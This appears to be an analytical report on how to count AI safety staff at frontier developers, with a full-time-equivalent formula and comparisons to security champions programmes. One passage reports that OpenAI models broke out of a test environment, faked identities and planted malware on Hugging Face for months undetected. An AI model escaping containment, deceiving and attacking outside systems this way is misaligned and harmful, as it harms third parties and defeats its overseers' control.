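| Full-time technical safety researchers | 2025 | 15 | An outside researcher |
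| Staff working on AI governance | 2025 | 10 | The same outside researcher |
| People who work on safety | May 2026 | About 200 | The chair of the board's safety committee |

All five numbers could be roughly right. Critics who give 16 as the size of OpenAI's safety staff leave out most of the people who test and guard its products. Citing the figure of 200 in OpenAI's defense does not address Kokotajlo's concern, which was about one kind of researcher that can become rarer even as the total rises.

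The line between the two kinds isn't sharp, though. Goldman pointed out that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective ways of stopping current models from writing malware or helping to make biological weapons. Two careful observers could classify the same researcher differently. Kokotajlo's count would have been more useful if he had explained where he drew the line.

### A count that shows its method

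The 2025 figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. The estimates total 629 FTEs, including 604 at organisations that were still active. They include 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A separate list of policy and governance work gives estimates of ten each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

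This ranking is the reverse of the one implied by Mentat's summary of Olson's column. OpenAI has the fewest technical safety researchers of the three in the 2025 list, but according to the summary it may have more safety staff than the other two combined. The simplest explanation is that many OpenAI staff work on product safety and relatively few publish alignment research. A reader trying to judge which developer takes safety most seriously will therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which count they use, even though both are honest.

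When asked about his method, the author said he looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its published work and the people associated with it, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". For the big companies, he also used their research agendas and included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. That rule suits an organisation that does only safety research. At a company like OpenAI, it excludes everyone whose team has another main purpose, and it is more likely to count people who publish than people who build safeguards.

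He wrote that large numbers of staff might "sometimes work on AI safety", which could significantly increase the effective number of safety staff at a company. He called this a weakness of his approach but did not estimate how many such people there are.

The comments roughly show how large the other errors are. One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, a third more than the list shows. Another reader noticed that the nonprofit Apart Research was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and the author removed the duplicate.

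A more general criticism came from a reader who compared the survey with its 2022 version and noticed that the new one had raised many of the estimates for past years. The reader argued that if the author keeps finding people he had missed, the current total is probably too low as well, perhaps by 50 to 100%. The author agreed that he had added organisations, but said that part of the change came from a new assumption in his model. The reader's correction would raise the OpenAI count from 15 researchers to between 22 and 30. That is still far below 200, which is further evidence that the two figures describe different groups.

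*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* may have overcounted safety staff outside the companies. It listed 25 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge that covers many subjects in the ethics and governance of AI. An employee of the centre questioned the figure in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's version, guessing that a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks of very advanced systems, which would reduce the entry to about six.

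It is difficult to judge OpenAI's reorganisations from the survey because, under the model's new assumption, each organisation has its present number of staff for every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010, its founding year, as the author acknowledged when a reader objected that his early totals were too high. OpenAI has 15 in every year from 2016, with no change when Superalignment opened or closed, so the survey can't be used to find out whether the number of researchers fell afterwards.

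The assumption also makes the survey's main finding, that the number of technical safety FTEs grows by 21% a year, less reliable. A commenter compared this with data on researchers who work on making AI more capable, and estimated that their number was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If both rates are right, the safety share of the field is shrinking. But the survey records growth only when a new organisation appears, so it misses any hiring at Anthropic or Google DeepMind since they were founded, and the true rate for safety could be higher.

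Even a perfect count of safety staff would not show how many are enough, and a company defending a small staff has to argue that it has enough. Readers of the survey tried to estimate the number needed by comparing other projects. One reader listed projects ranging from the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, to the law of gravitation, with Newton alone. The reader chose efforts such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, as the best comparison and concluded that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. Another reader replied that having too few would be much worse than having too many. The comparison figures came from ChatGPT, and the argument concerns the whole field rather than one company, so it doesn't give critics of OpenAI a target number.

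### Where the definition stops working

Anthropic and Google DeepMind show how far a company's own description can stretch a safety headcount.

Safety staff are hard to count at Anthropic because safety is the company's stated reason for existing. Former OpenAI staff founded it because they thought OpenAI was too casual about the danger, and Olson's February column, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), said this concern had become "a kind of ideology" there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". That purpose covers training a new version of Claude, its main model, and also selling it if the revenue pays for safety research.

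Taken literally, this would make every employee a member of the safety staff, whereas the 2025 survey counted 40. Based on the February workforce of about 2,000, safety staff could be anywhere from 2% to 100% of the company, depending on what one thinks of Anthropic's strategy. Someone who believes the world is safer with a cautious company at the frontier will want to count the people who keep it there, while someone who thinks the race itself is the danger will see those people as adding to it. An observer can avoid this dispute by counting only people whose daily task is to find or reduce a particular risk.

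Anthropic doesn't always have a reason to choose the larger number, either. Mowshowitz thought that in the S-1 the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and trying to sound as normal as possible. Investors may see a large safety staff as an expense, while regulators and job applicants may see it as a reason for trust. A company's description of its safety effort can change with the audience, so a reader should check who it was written for before using it in a count.

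Google DeepMind has the opposite problem, because its boundary is less clear than its purpose. It belongs to Google, which has staff who work on security, abuse and the robustness of AI models for its own products. The survey's count of 30 FTEs leaves them out, as Rohin Shah's estimate of Google's safety spending did. Google DeepMind also has staff who defend its Gemini models against misuse, and the survey's rule about full-time technical research probably excludes many of them.

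Adding Google's other teams would raise the count of safety staff by an unknown amount and require a different denominator. Dividing the number of security engineers across Google by the number of employees at Google DeepMind alone would give an inflated, meaningless percentage. Dividing by Google's whole workforce would be consistent, but the percentage would be diluted by staff in unrelated jobs, such as selling advertising. For Google DeepMind, a list of teams with the number of people in each is more informative than any percentage.

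### Percentages that fall without a departure

In February, Olson put Anthropic's workforce at roughly 2,000, and in March Intelligibberish put it at about 1,500. EconoTimes, citing the registration filing, reported about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gave the cost as $107,000 per worker a month, which works out to the same headcount. On either earlier figure, Anthropic more than doubled in about seven months, so its safety staff would have had to more than double to keep their share.

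OpenAI was also planning to grow quickly, to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish. If it reaches that number and keeps 200 safety staff, their share of the workforce will fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. Keeping the share at 4.4% would take about 155 more safety staff.

Whether a falling share of safety staff matters depends on who the new employees are. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs had grown from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's open positions in a year, and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's. Hiring salespeople lowers the safety percentage without reducing safety research, though it may increase the need for abuse monitoring, since more customers means more misuse. Hiring researchers who make models more capable is a better reason for concern, because each new ability needs testing. Safety staff as a share of technical staff is therefore a better measure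 than as a share of total staff, when an observer can get the number.

Intelligibberish also objected that the main areas in OpenAI's hiring plan were product development, engineering, research and sales, but not safety. That is weak evidence of neglect, because a new alignment researcher could easily fall under "research". Embedding can make planned safety hires as hard for outsiders to count as current safety staff.

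### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI could replace most of these estimates with one number. Kolter came close to giving it in his testimony, but he didn't define his figure of "about 200", break it down by team, or say how many work on safety full time. There is also no matching figure for 2024, so readers can't tell from his testimony whether the safety staff grew or shrank as OpenAI closed its teams.

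The Future of Life Institute's survey asked for a more exact figure, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not provide. They may have innocent reasons, such as not wanting to help recruiters at rival companies or not having a settled definition of safety staff. But a company that keeps its payroll by team can count at least its dedicated safety teams in an afternoon, and could publish the definition it used.

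Team names also quickly become unreliable evidence. A company that named Preparedness in a survey answer in the spring of 2026 would have needed to explain by August whether the name still referred to a team. An outsider would learn more about OpenAI's reorganisations from two counts made a year apart with the same definition than from any of the counts so far. Even if the definition were too narrow or too broad, it would distort both counts in much the same way, so the change between them could still be informative. The exception is a year in which the company moves its safety staff into other teams, because a count of dedicated staff will fall even if everyone keeps doing the same work.

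## Adjusting a headcount for embedded work

To compare safety staffing before and after a company moves people out of its dedicated teams, an observer has to add the time that people elsewhere in the company spend on safety. Statisticians have long done this for research and development (R&D), which firms also spread across departments. According to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for R&D statistics, counting only the people whose main job is R&D understates the total, while counting everyone who does any R&D overstates it. The OECD therefore asks for a figure in full-time equivalents (FTEs) alongside the headcount.

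### The formula

The same method works for safety:

total safety effort = dedicated staff + the sum over all other groups of (people in the group × share of their time spent on safety)

The adjusted headcount, in full-time equivalents (FTEs), is E = D + n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + …, where D is the number of people on dedicated safety teams. Each of them counts as one FTE because they work only on safety. The remaining staff are divided into groups, such as the engineers on one product. The first group has n₁ people, who spend an average share f₁ of their working time on safety, and so on for the other groups.

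The OECD's version adds up the hours that other staff spend on R&D and divides them by the standard hours of one full-time worker. If twenty engineers each spend half of a 40-hour week on safety, they work 400 hours on it in total, which is ten FTEs by either method. The calculation also covers people who change jobs during the year. In one of the OECD's examples, an employee who spends 40% of her time on R&D but works there for only six months counts as 0.2 FTE.

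Outsiders can estimate D from team pages and job titles, with the errors any such count has. They can sometimes find the size of the whole workforce, but they can only guess how it divides into groups. They can't observe f, because a research engineer's public profile doesn't show how she divides her week.

The company may not know f either, but it could find out. Universities commonly estimate R&D effort by surveying how staff spend their time, and businesses make similar estimates for ordinary management purposes. The benchmarking organisation APQC, in *Research and development (R&D) FTEs as a percentage of total business entity*, tells companies to prorate employees by the hours they spend on each activity, assuming a 40-hour week.

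Developers have started to publish other internal figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, none of which covers staff time: the share of AI research and development done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal processes and data, and those evaluators could check a claim about f.

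### A company that closes a team

Suppose a company has 200 dedicated safety staff and nobody else there works on safety. It closes a team of 30, of whom 10 leave the company and 20 move to research and product teams. The dedicated count falls to 170 however the 20 spend their time, but the total safety effort depends on how much of that time still goes to safety. The last column shows how much of a 40-hour week each of 1,000 other engineers would have to spend on safety to bring the total back to the equivalent of 200 full-time staff.

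| Movers' time spent on safety | Dedicated count | Total effort (FTEs) | Extra time needed from each of 1,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 170 | 190 | 1%, or 24 minutes |
| 50% | 170 | 180 | 2%, or 48 minutes |
| 20% | 170 | 174 | 2.6%, or about 62 minutes |
| None | 170 | 170 | 3%, or 72 minutes |

Even if all 20 people who moved continue safety work full time, the company has lost ten FTEs, because ten people left. In the 50% case, departures and embedding each account for half of the fall. Critics would therefore be wrong to blame the whole fall on embedding, and the company would be leaving out the resignations if it described the closure as a simple transfer.

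A claim of 48 minutes a week is small enough to be plausible, and no outsider could disprove it. If it is true, three observers could publish very different numbers for the same company. One who counts only dedicated staff would report 170, one who counts everyone doing any safety work would report 1,190, and one who measures time would report 200. Only the observer who measures time would see that the effort hasn't changed.

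The closure date also affects the result. If the company closes the team at the end of June and the movers then spend half their time on safety, safety effort is 200 FTEs for the first six months and 180 for the next six. The annual average is 190, so a yearly report would show only half of the fall. The rest would appear in the next year's report, when reporters may have stopped asking about the closed team.

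### When the ranking reverses

Counting embedded work can also change which of two companies ranks higher. In another invented example, two companies have 2,000 staff each. Company A has 100 dedicated safety staff and no embedded work. Company B has 60 dedicated safety staff, plus 800 engineers who each spend a share f of their time on safety. Dedicated safety staff make up 5% of A's workforce and 3% of B's.

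B's total effort is 60 + 800f, which passes A's 100 once f exceeds 5%, or two hours a week per engineer. B has 76 FTEs if its engineers give 2% of their time and 140 if they give 10%. Outsiders can't observe f, so a critic and a defender of B could agree on every number they can observe and still disagree about which company puts more effort into safety.

The share of time each person doing embedded work would have to spend on safety to reverse the comparison is the gap in dedicated staff divided by the number of those people, here 40 divided by 800, or 5%. A company with 4,000 engineers could close the same gap if each spent 1% of the week, or 24 minutes, on safety. The biggest companies can therefore defend a low headcount by claiming very little safety time per employee, and such small claims are the hardest to test.

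Some people outside A's safety teams probably do safety work too. If 800 of A's engineers spend 3% of their time on it, A has 124 FTEs, and B's engineers would have to spend more than 8% of theirs for B's total to be higher. Anyone who adds embedded work to B's total has to look for it at A too.

An OECD rule would change the result again. The OECD recommends checking whether anyone who spends less than 10% of the year on R&D, or about 20 working days, makes a significant contribution, and it leaves such people out of its totals. It does this because very small contributions could greatly exaggerate the number of R&D staff. Suppose each of B's 800 engineers gives 6% of their time. The formula gives B 108 FTEs and the lead, but the OECD's rule excludes the engineers, which leaves B with 60.

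Now suppose that 80 of those engineers spend 60% of their time on safety and the other 720 spend none. The average is still 6%, but all 48 FTEs come from people well above the threshold, so B keeps its lead. An average share is not enough to judge a company's claim. It helps to ask how many people outside the safety teams spend at least half a day a week (10% of a 40-hour week) on safety.

### Applying the formula to the 3.4%

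Olson counted 373 safety staff at the four developers, which had about 10,600 other employees. If those other employees averaged 3.5% of their time on safety, or 84 minutes a week, they would add the equivalent of about 372 full-time staff and double the total. The safety share of all working time would rise from 3.4% to 6.8%. If they averaged 10%, the share would reach 13%.

Those averages include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, most of whom probably do no safety work. If only half of the other employees are technical, each technical employee would have to spend 7% of the week, or nearly three hours, on safety to double the total. That is still possible at a company where engineers routinely test and fix the models they build. The 13% figure would then require technical staff to average 20%, or a full day a week, which is much less likely.

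The count of 373 is therefore a weak measure of total effort. It is closer to a lower bound, provided that those people work on safety full time.

Defenders of the companies have no better evidence than critics do, and an unmeasured f can support almost any claim. If a defender assumes 10% and a critic assumes zero, their adjusted headcounts differ by a factor of nearly four. Only the company can measure f, so a company that cites embedded work to defend a low headcount should supply the figure.

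### Problems with adding up the hours

One thousand engineers who each spend 48 minutes a week on safety provide 800 hours, the same as 20 full-time researchers. For some tasks the engineers may be the better choice. Forty-eight minutes is long enough to review a colleague's test results or report a model's odd behaviour, and a thousand people will notice more oddities than 20. But nobody working 48 minutes a week can design an experiment on whether models deceive their trainers and see it through several months of failed attempts, so the engineers can't replace full-time researchers on that kind of work.

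An observer should apply the formula separately to each kind of safety work. Otherwise, hours spent on chatbot filters can offset the closure of an alignment team in the adjusted headcount.

AI agents could make staff hours understate the work done in both dedicated and product teams. Anthropic reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building AI, and an engineer with an agent could start a long test in her 48 minutes and read the results the next week. The formula has no term for agents, and it is hard to say how many FTEs an agent is worth.

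Companies can also raise f by relabelling product work as safety work, because much of what makes a model safer also makes it a better product. For example, a chatbot that invents fewer facts does less harm and keeps more customers. Suppose the 1,000 engineers already spent 5% of their time on such fixes. If the company starts to call this safety work, its reported effort rises by 50 FTEs, more than the entire closed team, even though the engineers do the same work as before.

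R&D statisticians have the same difficulty. OECD's *Main Definitions and Conventions for the Measurement of Research and Experimental Development* (1994), a summary of an earlier edition of the manual, describes the line between developing a product and getting it ready for sale as possibly the greatest source of error in measuring R&D. Statisticians classify a task by its purpose, or by its main purpose if it has several. For example, a routine blood test for a doctor is medical care, but a special programme of blood tests for a new drug is R&D.

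Applied to safety, that rule would count work whose main aim is to find or reduce a particular harm, and exclude work that the product team would have done anyway to please customers. It would also exclude some work that does reduce harm. The OECD was less strict about expensive prototypes such as the first of a new line of icebreakers, which may be used both for research and for breaking ice. It said that only part of such a project should count as R&D. An observer could split an engineer's hours in the same way, but someone has to choose the split, and the company has an interest in choosing one that counts more hours as safety work.

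The headcount also needs a rule for support staff. The OECD counts an accountant who works only for one research team as R&D staff, but not the general accounting department that handles the team's budget along with everyone else's. By the same reasoning, an engineer who maintains the safety researchers' testing system counts towards safety effort, but one who maintains computers for the whole company does not. Without a limit like this, a company could present almost any job as a contribution to safety.

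Double counting is easier to detect. Suppose the invented company keeps its 20 movers on its list of 190 dedicated staff and also counts half of their time under their new teams. It reports 190 + 10 = 200 FTEs and appears to have lost nothing, though the true figure is 180. If the movers work full time on safety, the same mistake gives 210 FTEs, so the company's safety effort appears to have grown after it closed a team.

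The OECD prevents this with a convention that nobody can count as more than one FTE in a year. An FTE figure therefore can't exceed the number of people it covers, which gives outsiders a simple check on any company that publishes both. The OECD also prefers to count heads on a fixed date. A count of everyone who worked in each team during the year would include a researcher twice if she changed teams in July.

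Outsiders can make the same mistake with public headcounts. If some of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff work in research teams, an observer who uses 200 as D and then adds an estimate for embedded work counts those people twice.

Finally, f tends to fall under deadlines, since work with a due date usually comes first. If the 20 movers start at 50% and drop to 20% over a year of launches, total effort falls from 180 to 174 FTEs, even if no one resigns or transfers and no change is announced.

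Little direct evidence shows how large this effect is. Zeff reported shorter release cycles at OpenAI, which mean more frequent deadlines but don't show how employees spent their time. Deadlines can also raise f temporarily, because employees have to finish the company's required tests before a launch.

### Reporting a range

Nobody outside the company knows f, so an observer should report a range with the dedicated count as its floor. For the invented company, the floor is 170 FTEs. The total is 190 if every mover still works on safety full time, and any higher figure needs evidence that other engineers do more safety work than before.

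Both ends of that range are below 200, so unless there is such evidence, the observer can conclude, without knowing what the movers are doing, that effort fell. If nobody had left, the range would be 170 to 200, and the company's claim to have lost nothing would be possible but unproved.

The floor is reliable only if everyone counted in it works solely on safety. If someone with a safety title spends most of the week on product launches, an observer should move her to the second part of the formula and count only the time she spends on safety.

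The range of estimates widens as a company grows. If all 200 of OpenAI's safety staff are dedicated, and its other 4,300 employees spend between 0% and 5% of their time on safety, total safety effort is between 200 and 415 FTEs. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. With the same 200 dedicated staff and the same 0% to 5% from everyone else, the range would then be 200 to 590 FTEs.

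Tracking one company over time avoids much of this uncertainty. Suppose the invented company's 1,000 other engineers had always spent 3% of their time on safety. Total effort would be 230 FTEs before the closure and, with the movers at 50%, 210 after it, which is still a fall of 20. The observer doesn't need to know the engineers' share, only whether it changed. Comparing two companies doesn't avoid the uncertainty in this way, because each has its own unknown share.

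The adjusted headcount can be compared across years only if the observer keeps to one definition of safety work and counts on the same date each year. Hiring can still distort the comparison. If the company doubles its engineers to 2,000 and the new ones also spend 3% of their time on safety, the formula adds 30 FTEs, although no engineer does more safety work than before and there may be more new products to check. Safety effort as a share of technical staff time is a useful second figure for a company that is hiring fast.

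In a year when a company reorganises its safety teams, what matters most is how much time the reassigned staff spend on safety work, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them. The company could survey them every quarter, or let outside evaluators do so, since staff may overstate their safety work to their own employer. For OpenAI's Preparedness team, comparing the share of time that members spent on preparedness work in June 2026 with the share in December would show whether the effort had fallen.

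## Judging whether embedding improves the work

Members of OpenAI's Preparedness team could spend as much time on preparedness in December 2026 as they did in June and still do it better or worse. The quality of their work also depends on whether specialists hear about risky plans in time and whether anyone acts on their findings, which hours don't measure. Mark Chen argues for integration on the grounds that safety should shape decisions earlier and more directly, which would be an improvement in quality.

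### What embedding could improve

The simplest argument for embedding is that a specialist who sits with the people training a model can object to a plan before they have spent money on it. Suppose a team wants to add a large collection of virology papers to the training data. During planning, a biosecurity specialist can ask the team to leave out the riskiest papers. After training, she can only ask for a filter on the finished model or a very expensive second training run.

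Some evidence for this comes from responsible AI, the field that deals with fairness, privacy and similar problems in AI products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done this work at technology companies. Interviewees had good experiences when a product team consulted them at the design stage and could still change direction. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before launching it, when changes had to be rushed if they were possible at all.

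Embedding can also give specialists easier access to the model, its code and the engineers who understand it. One interviewee said she rationed her requests because she was supposed to contact the engineers, but not too often. An embedded engineer can also often repair a fault herself, while an outside reviewer can only recommend a repair. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that never took effect.

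Finally, an embedded safety colleague is harder to ignore than a reviewer who arrives at the end of a project. A director at a large technology company said in an interview that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that small teams couldn't audit every product. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Chen's argument is strongest on timing. His memo described faster training and shorter release cycles, and a reviewer who arrives at the end of a short cycle must either rush the review or delay the release. If safety staff also help shape launch decisions, as he told Wired they should, they will be harder to ignore, though that doesn't give them the power to block a launch.

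He made no public claim about access or repairs, and OpenAI's safety staff may already have had access and been able to make repairs. Johannes Heidecke's work as head of safety systems covered rule-based reward systems, according to The Next Web. These systems use written rules to score a model's answers during training, so the people who write the rules are already changing the model. The July reorganisation changed management, so a specialist will hear about plans earlier only if her managers pass them on or move her.

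Later releases can help test the claim about timing. Zeff reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the week the reorganisation became public, and that the company said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. If safety staff now have an earlier say, they should catch more of this behaviour during training, and OpenAI should be able to describe what they changed. One release wouldn't be enough to judge by, because a more capable model can also have new faults.

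### What a host team can take away

The short release cycles in Chen's memo also support the main argument against embedding, that the host team's deadlines take priority over safety work. Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the time and money for ethics work and resisted anything likely to delay a launch. One former employee of a large company said that nobody there was hostile to her suggestions, but teams felt they had no time for them.

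However, most of these ethics workers belonged to responsible-AI, trust and safety or civic integrity teams, so having their own team did not protect their work from launch dates either. A dedicated team can still protect the rest of its members' time. If a product manager turns down a fairness test, a member of a central team can spend the week on research, while a specialist who reports to that manager will probably spend it on the launch.

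*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of responsible-AI work published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to keep to timelines and budgets that model developers or product teams had set, which left them time for only superficial bias checks.

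Company-wide policies may do little to change how teams work. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) reports on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at one large technology company, some working on a single product and others serving many. All had access to the same company-wide training, but their own teams' policies and practices typically guided their everyday work.

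Embedded specialists may also find it harder to get promoted. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who were working on practical responsible-AI projects in late 2019. Those embedded in product teams often had to express their results in standard product measures, such as clicks, new users and the rate at which customers leave. A specialist who talks her team out of a harmful feature has nothing to report in those measures. Eleven of the 26 did the work outside their official jobs, and one said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews.

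Fourteen of the 26 worked on their projects alone. A lone specialist has nobody nearby to spot a flaw in her test or teach her a new method, and Deng and colleagues point to mentoring and peer support as ways people learn this work on the job. But the interviews describe companies that had barely begun to staff responsible AI, which is different from moving experienced, paid specialists out of a team. A company that moves its specialists could avoid some of the isolation by having a safety lead write their performance reviews and by keeping the old team's regular meetings.

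Long-range research is probably the easiest work for a host team to drop. Rakova and colleagues heard that product teams on short timelines ignored measures of long-term outcomes, and that research teams also struggled to justify responsible-AI projects. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the AGI safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 had not coordinated their departures but were "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Embedding can't fully explain these departures, because Kokotajlo himself left the month before OpenAI closed Superalignment, a dedicated safety team.

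Risks that span several teams may end up with no owner. One person Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that new fairness concerns tended to prompt the question "Whose job is this?" OpenAI's division of preparedness by subject could create such gaps. A few weeks earlier, The Next Web reported, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models faked identities and planted malware. A case like that involves hacking, deception by the models and the security of OpenAI's test systems, so several teams could each expect another to handle it.

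Yet the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it, at a time when OpenAI still had a Preparedness team responsible for all catastrophic risk. A central team evidently doesn't guarantee that somebody will notice such a risk, though it does make clear who should have been looking. By OpenAI's account, the subject leaders now all report to Saachi Jain. She can fill the gaps between their areas only if she has the time, or her own staff, to look for those gaps.

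Reorganising disrupts people's work wherever they end up. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that frequent reorganisations cut them off from people whose cooperation they had spent time winning. One had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what others had already tried. OpenAI has rearranged its preparedness work several times since 2024, and the Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff, according to The Next Web. Even if embedding is the better arrangement, another reorganisation could come before it has had time to help.

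### Integration alongside specialists

Encouragingly, Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI work had become more routine in studies published since 2023. Many practitioners now describe established procedures for fairness testing, and teams more often think about bias while they are still defining the problem, the kind of early involvement Chen wants. At some companies, good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets, so it no longer depends on goodwill.

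Over the same period, companies created more specialist jobs in responsible AI, so the progress doesn't show that ordinary teams can manage without specialists. The review advises companies to build responsible-AI checks into product reviews, model evaluations and launch decisions, and also to have dedicated staff, clear responsibilities and a way to escalate concerns. A company that only builds in the checks is following half of this advice.

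Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can show why staff think an arrangement fails, but not how many harms a different one would have prevented. The people who agree to talk may also be unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

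### Security champions

Software security is a closer comparison, and staff counts are available for it. The Next Web, defending OpenAI's change, noted that plenty of security organisations had also moved their analysis closer to the engineers and called it an improvement. Many of them use security champions, who are product team engineers trained by a central security group to handle security in their teams. OWASP SAMM, a free guide to building secure software, recommends one for every development team. The champion attends regular briefings, acts as the link to the security group and has "a set number of hours per week" for the job. This fixes the time for security work in advance, while outsiders cannot see what share of their time OpenAI's embedded staff have for safety.

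In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams looked at whether central groups do less security work as developers do more. They used 12 years of data from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a survey in which assessors interview about 20 people at a company and record which of some 120 security activities it carries out. Migues worked for Synopsys, the software vendor that ran the survey. The data cover 211 companies up to 2020, and the table gives staff numbers from each company's latest assessment. Each row ranks the companies separately, so a column doesn't describe a single company.

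| | Lowest 10% | Median | Highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 100 | 800 | 7,500 |
| Central security group | 1 | 6 | 35 |
| Security champions | 0 | 0 | 78 |

In the last five years of the data, developers took on more security activities, and the central groups also did more for developers and managers. Weir and colleagues had expected the central groups to hand over work to developers. The central groups grew substantially between 2016 and 2018, then stayed about the same size or shrank slightly. Champion networks were less stable. Many companies set one up after 2016, but some abandoned theirs between assessments.

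*BSIMM14* (2023), a later edition of the survey, now published by the vendor Black Duck, covers 130 firms with about 3,600 central specialists, 7,500 champions and 270,000 developers. That is one specialist for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36. Eighty of the firms had champions. Their networks averaged 93 champions, but the median was 40, so a few very large networks pull up the average.

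Firms with champions carried out more security activities, but Black Duck concedes that it can't tell cause from effect, because older security programmes are more likely to have champions and also tend to score higher. Its figures for the share of firms with champions are also inconsistent. One passage gives more than 80% in the highest-scoring group and 20% in the lowest, while another gives 88% and 38%. The score counts activities rather than attacks prevented, and running a champions programme is one of those activities.

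One result does support the case for a smaller central group. High-scoring firms had fewer central specialists per developer but more champions than low-scoring firms, so champions may let each specialist serve more engineers. But the same pattern could appear if many low-scoring firms were small. The lowest-scoring fifth had 3.8 specialists per 100 developers, and a firm with 25 developers exceeds that ratio with one specialist.

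The survey can't show what happens when a company closes its central group, because only companies that have one can take part. In the companies it covers, champions work alongside a group that trains them and sets standards. Synopsys' *BSIMM15* (2025) also describes sharing responsibility with engineers as a response to the much wider scope of security work. Chen wrote that demands on safety were also increasing. If OpenAI followed the pattern in security, it would spread safety work among engineers and keep its central staff.

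Even spreading security through a company takes full-time staff. SANS (2026) estimates from a survey of security awareness programmes that embedding security in a company's culture takes at least 4.3 full-time staff. SANS sells security training, so it has an interest in larger programmes. Synopsys warns in a guide to organising security that product leaders who manage security themselves have to keep giving it priority under pressure to release quickly.

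Embedding can settle who owns security within a product. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which draws on practitioners' webinars, recommends mixed teams partly because developers may be unwilling to take responsibility for security and it is often unclear who is responsible. But a fault that affects several products still needs an owner above the individual product teams.

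The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because a champions programme keeps specialists at the centre and gives some ordinary engineers a second duty. When OpenAI closed Superalignment and Mission Alignment, it moved specialists out of a central team. Its preparedness arrangement since the end of July could be closer to the security pattern, but only if the subject leaders' staff still report to Jain and work with contacts in the research teams.

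One specialist per 75 developers should also not be a target for AI safety, because security specialists have established tests for many common faults, while some safety staff are still inventing theirs. For the same reason, OpenAI's higher ratio, with roughly 200 safety staff or about one for every 22 other employees, doesn't show that its safety staffing is generous.

### Which safety work gains and which loses

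Embedding looks most promising for work that has a known method and a product to apply it to, such as safety training, building classifiers, monitoring abuse and running existing tests on new models. Like fairness testing and security review, these jobs benefit from an early start, and the engineers nearby can fix what the specialist finds. The security record suggests that a company that embeds safety work should set aside a fixed share of time for it and keep a central group to train people and maintain standards.

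Embedding looks riskier for long-range alignment research and for inventing new tests, but there is less evidence about this work. Rakova and colleagues excluded people whose jobs were solely research, so their findings on product measures don't apply directly to alignment researchers. Embedding an alignment researcher in a research team could be reasonable if the team's manager judges people by their discoveries and can wait a year for one.

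It is uncertain how well any of this carries over to catastrophic risk. Deng and colleagues mostly reviewed studies of older kinds of machine learning, and they say it is unclear whether the findings hold for the development of general-purpose models. They call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

People who test for catastrophic risk have one advantage over ethics workers. Ali and colleagues found that when ethics workers recommended fairness tools, engineers asked what score a model had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds, so an embedded tester can point to a written limit as well as her own judgment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI companies can learn from past disasters, argues that it matters whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive or debates it each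 time.

In other ways, embedding is riskier for this work. Most of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. A biased product or a security hole usually causes complaints while the company can still fix it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may cause no complaints until a disaster, so a busy host team may get no reminder that it is neglecting safety work.

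The champions model also depends on teaching the basics to one engineer in every team, and no company should spread knowledge of how to make biological weapons that widely. Work on biological risk probably needs a small group of specialists that has time reserved for it and sends members to the teams training the model. Engineers in those teams could still run many of the routine tests.

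## Checking who can delay or stop a release

A company can launch a model over the objection of an embedded safety specialist, even if her hours are protected and she finishes her tests on time. Whether she can prevent the launch depends on whether she has the authority to stop a release, which has little to do with the size of the safety staff. OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety, but its published rules don't let any of them block a release. A committee of part-time directors can block one, and it had four members when OpenAI named them in 2024.

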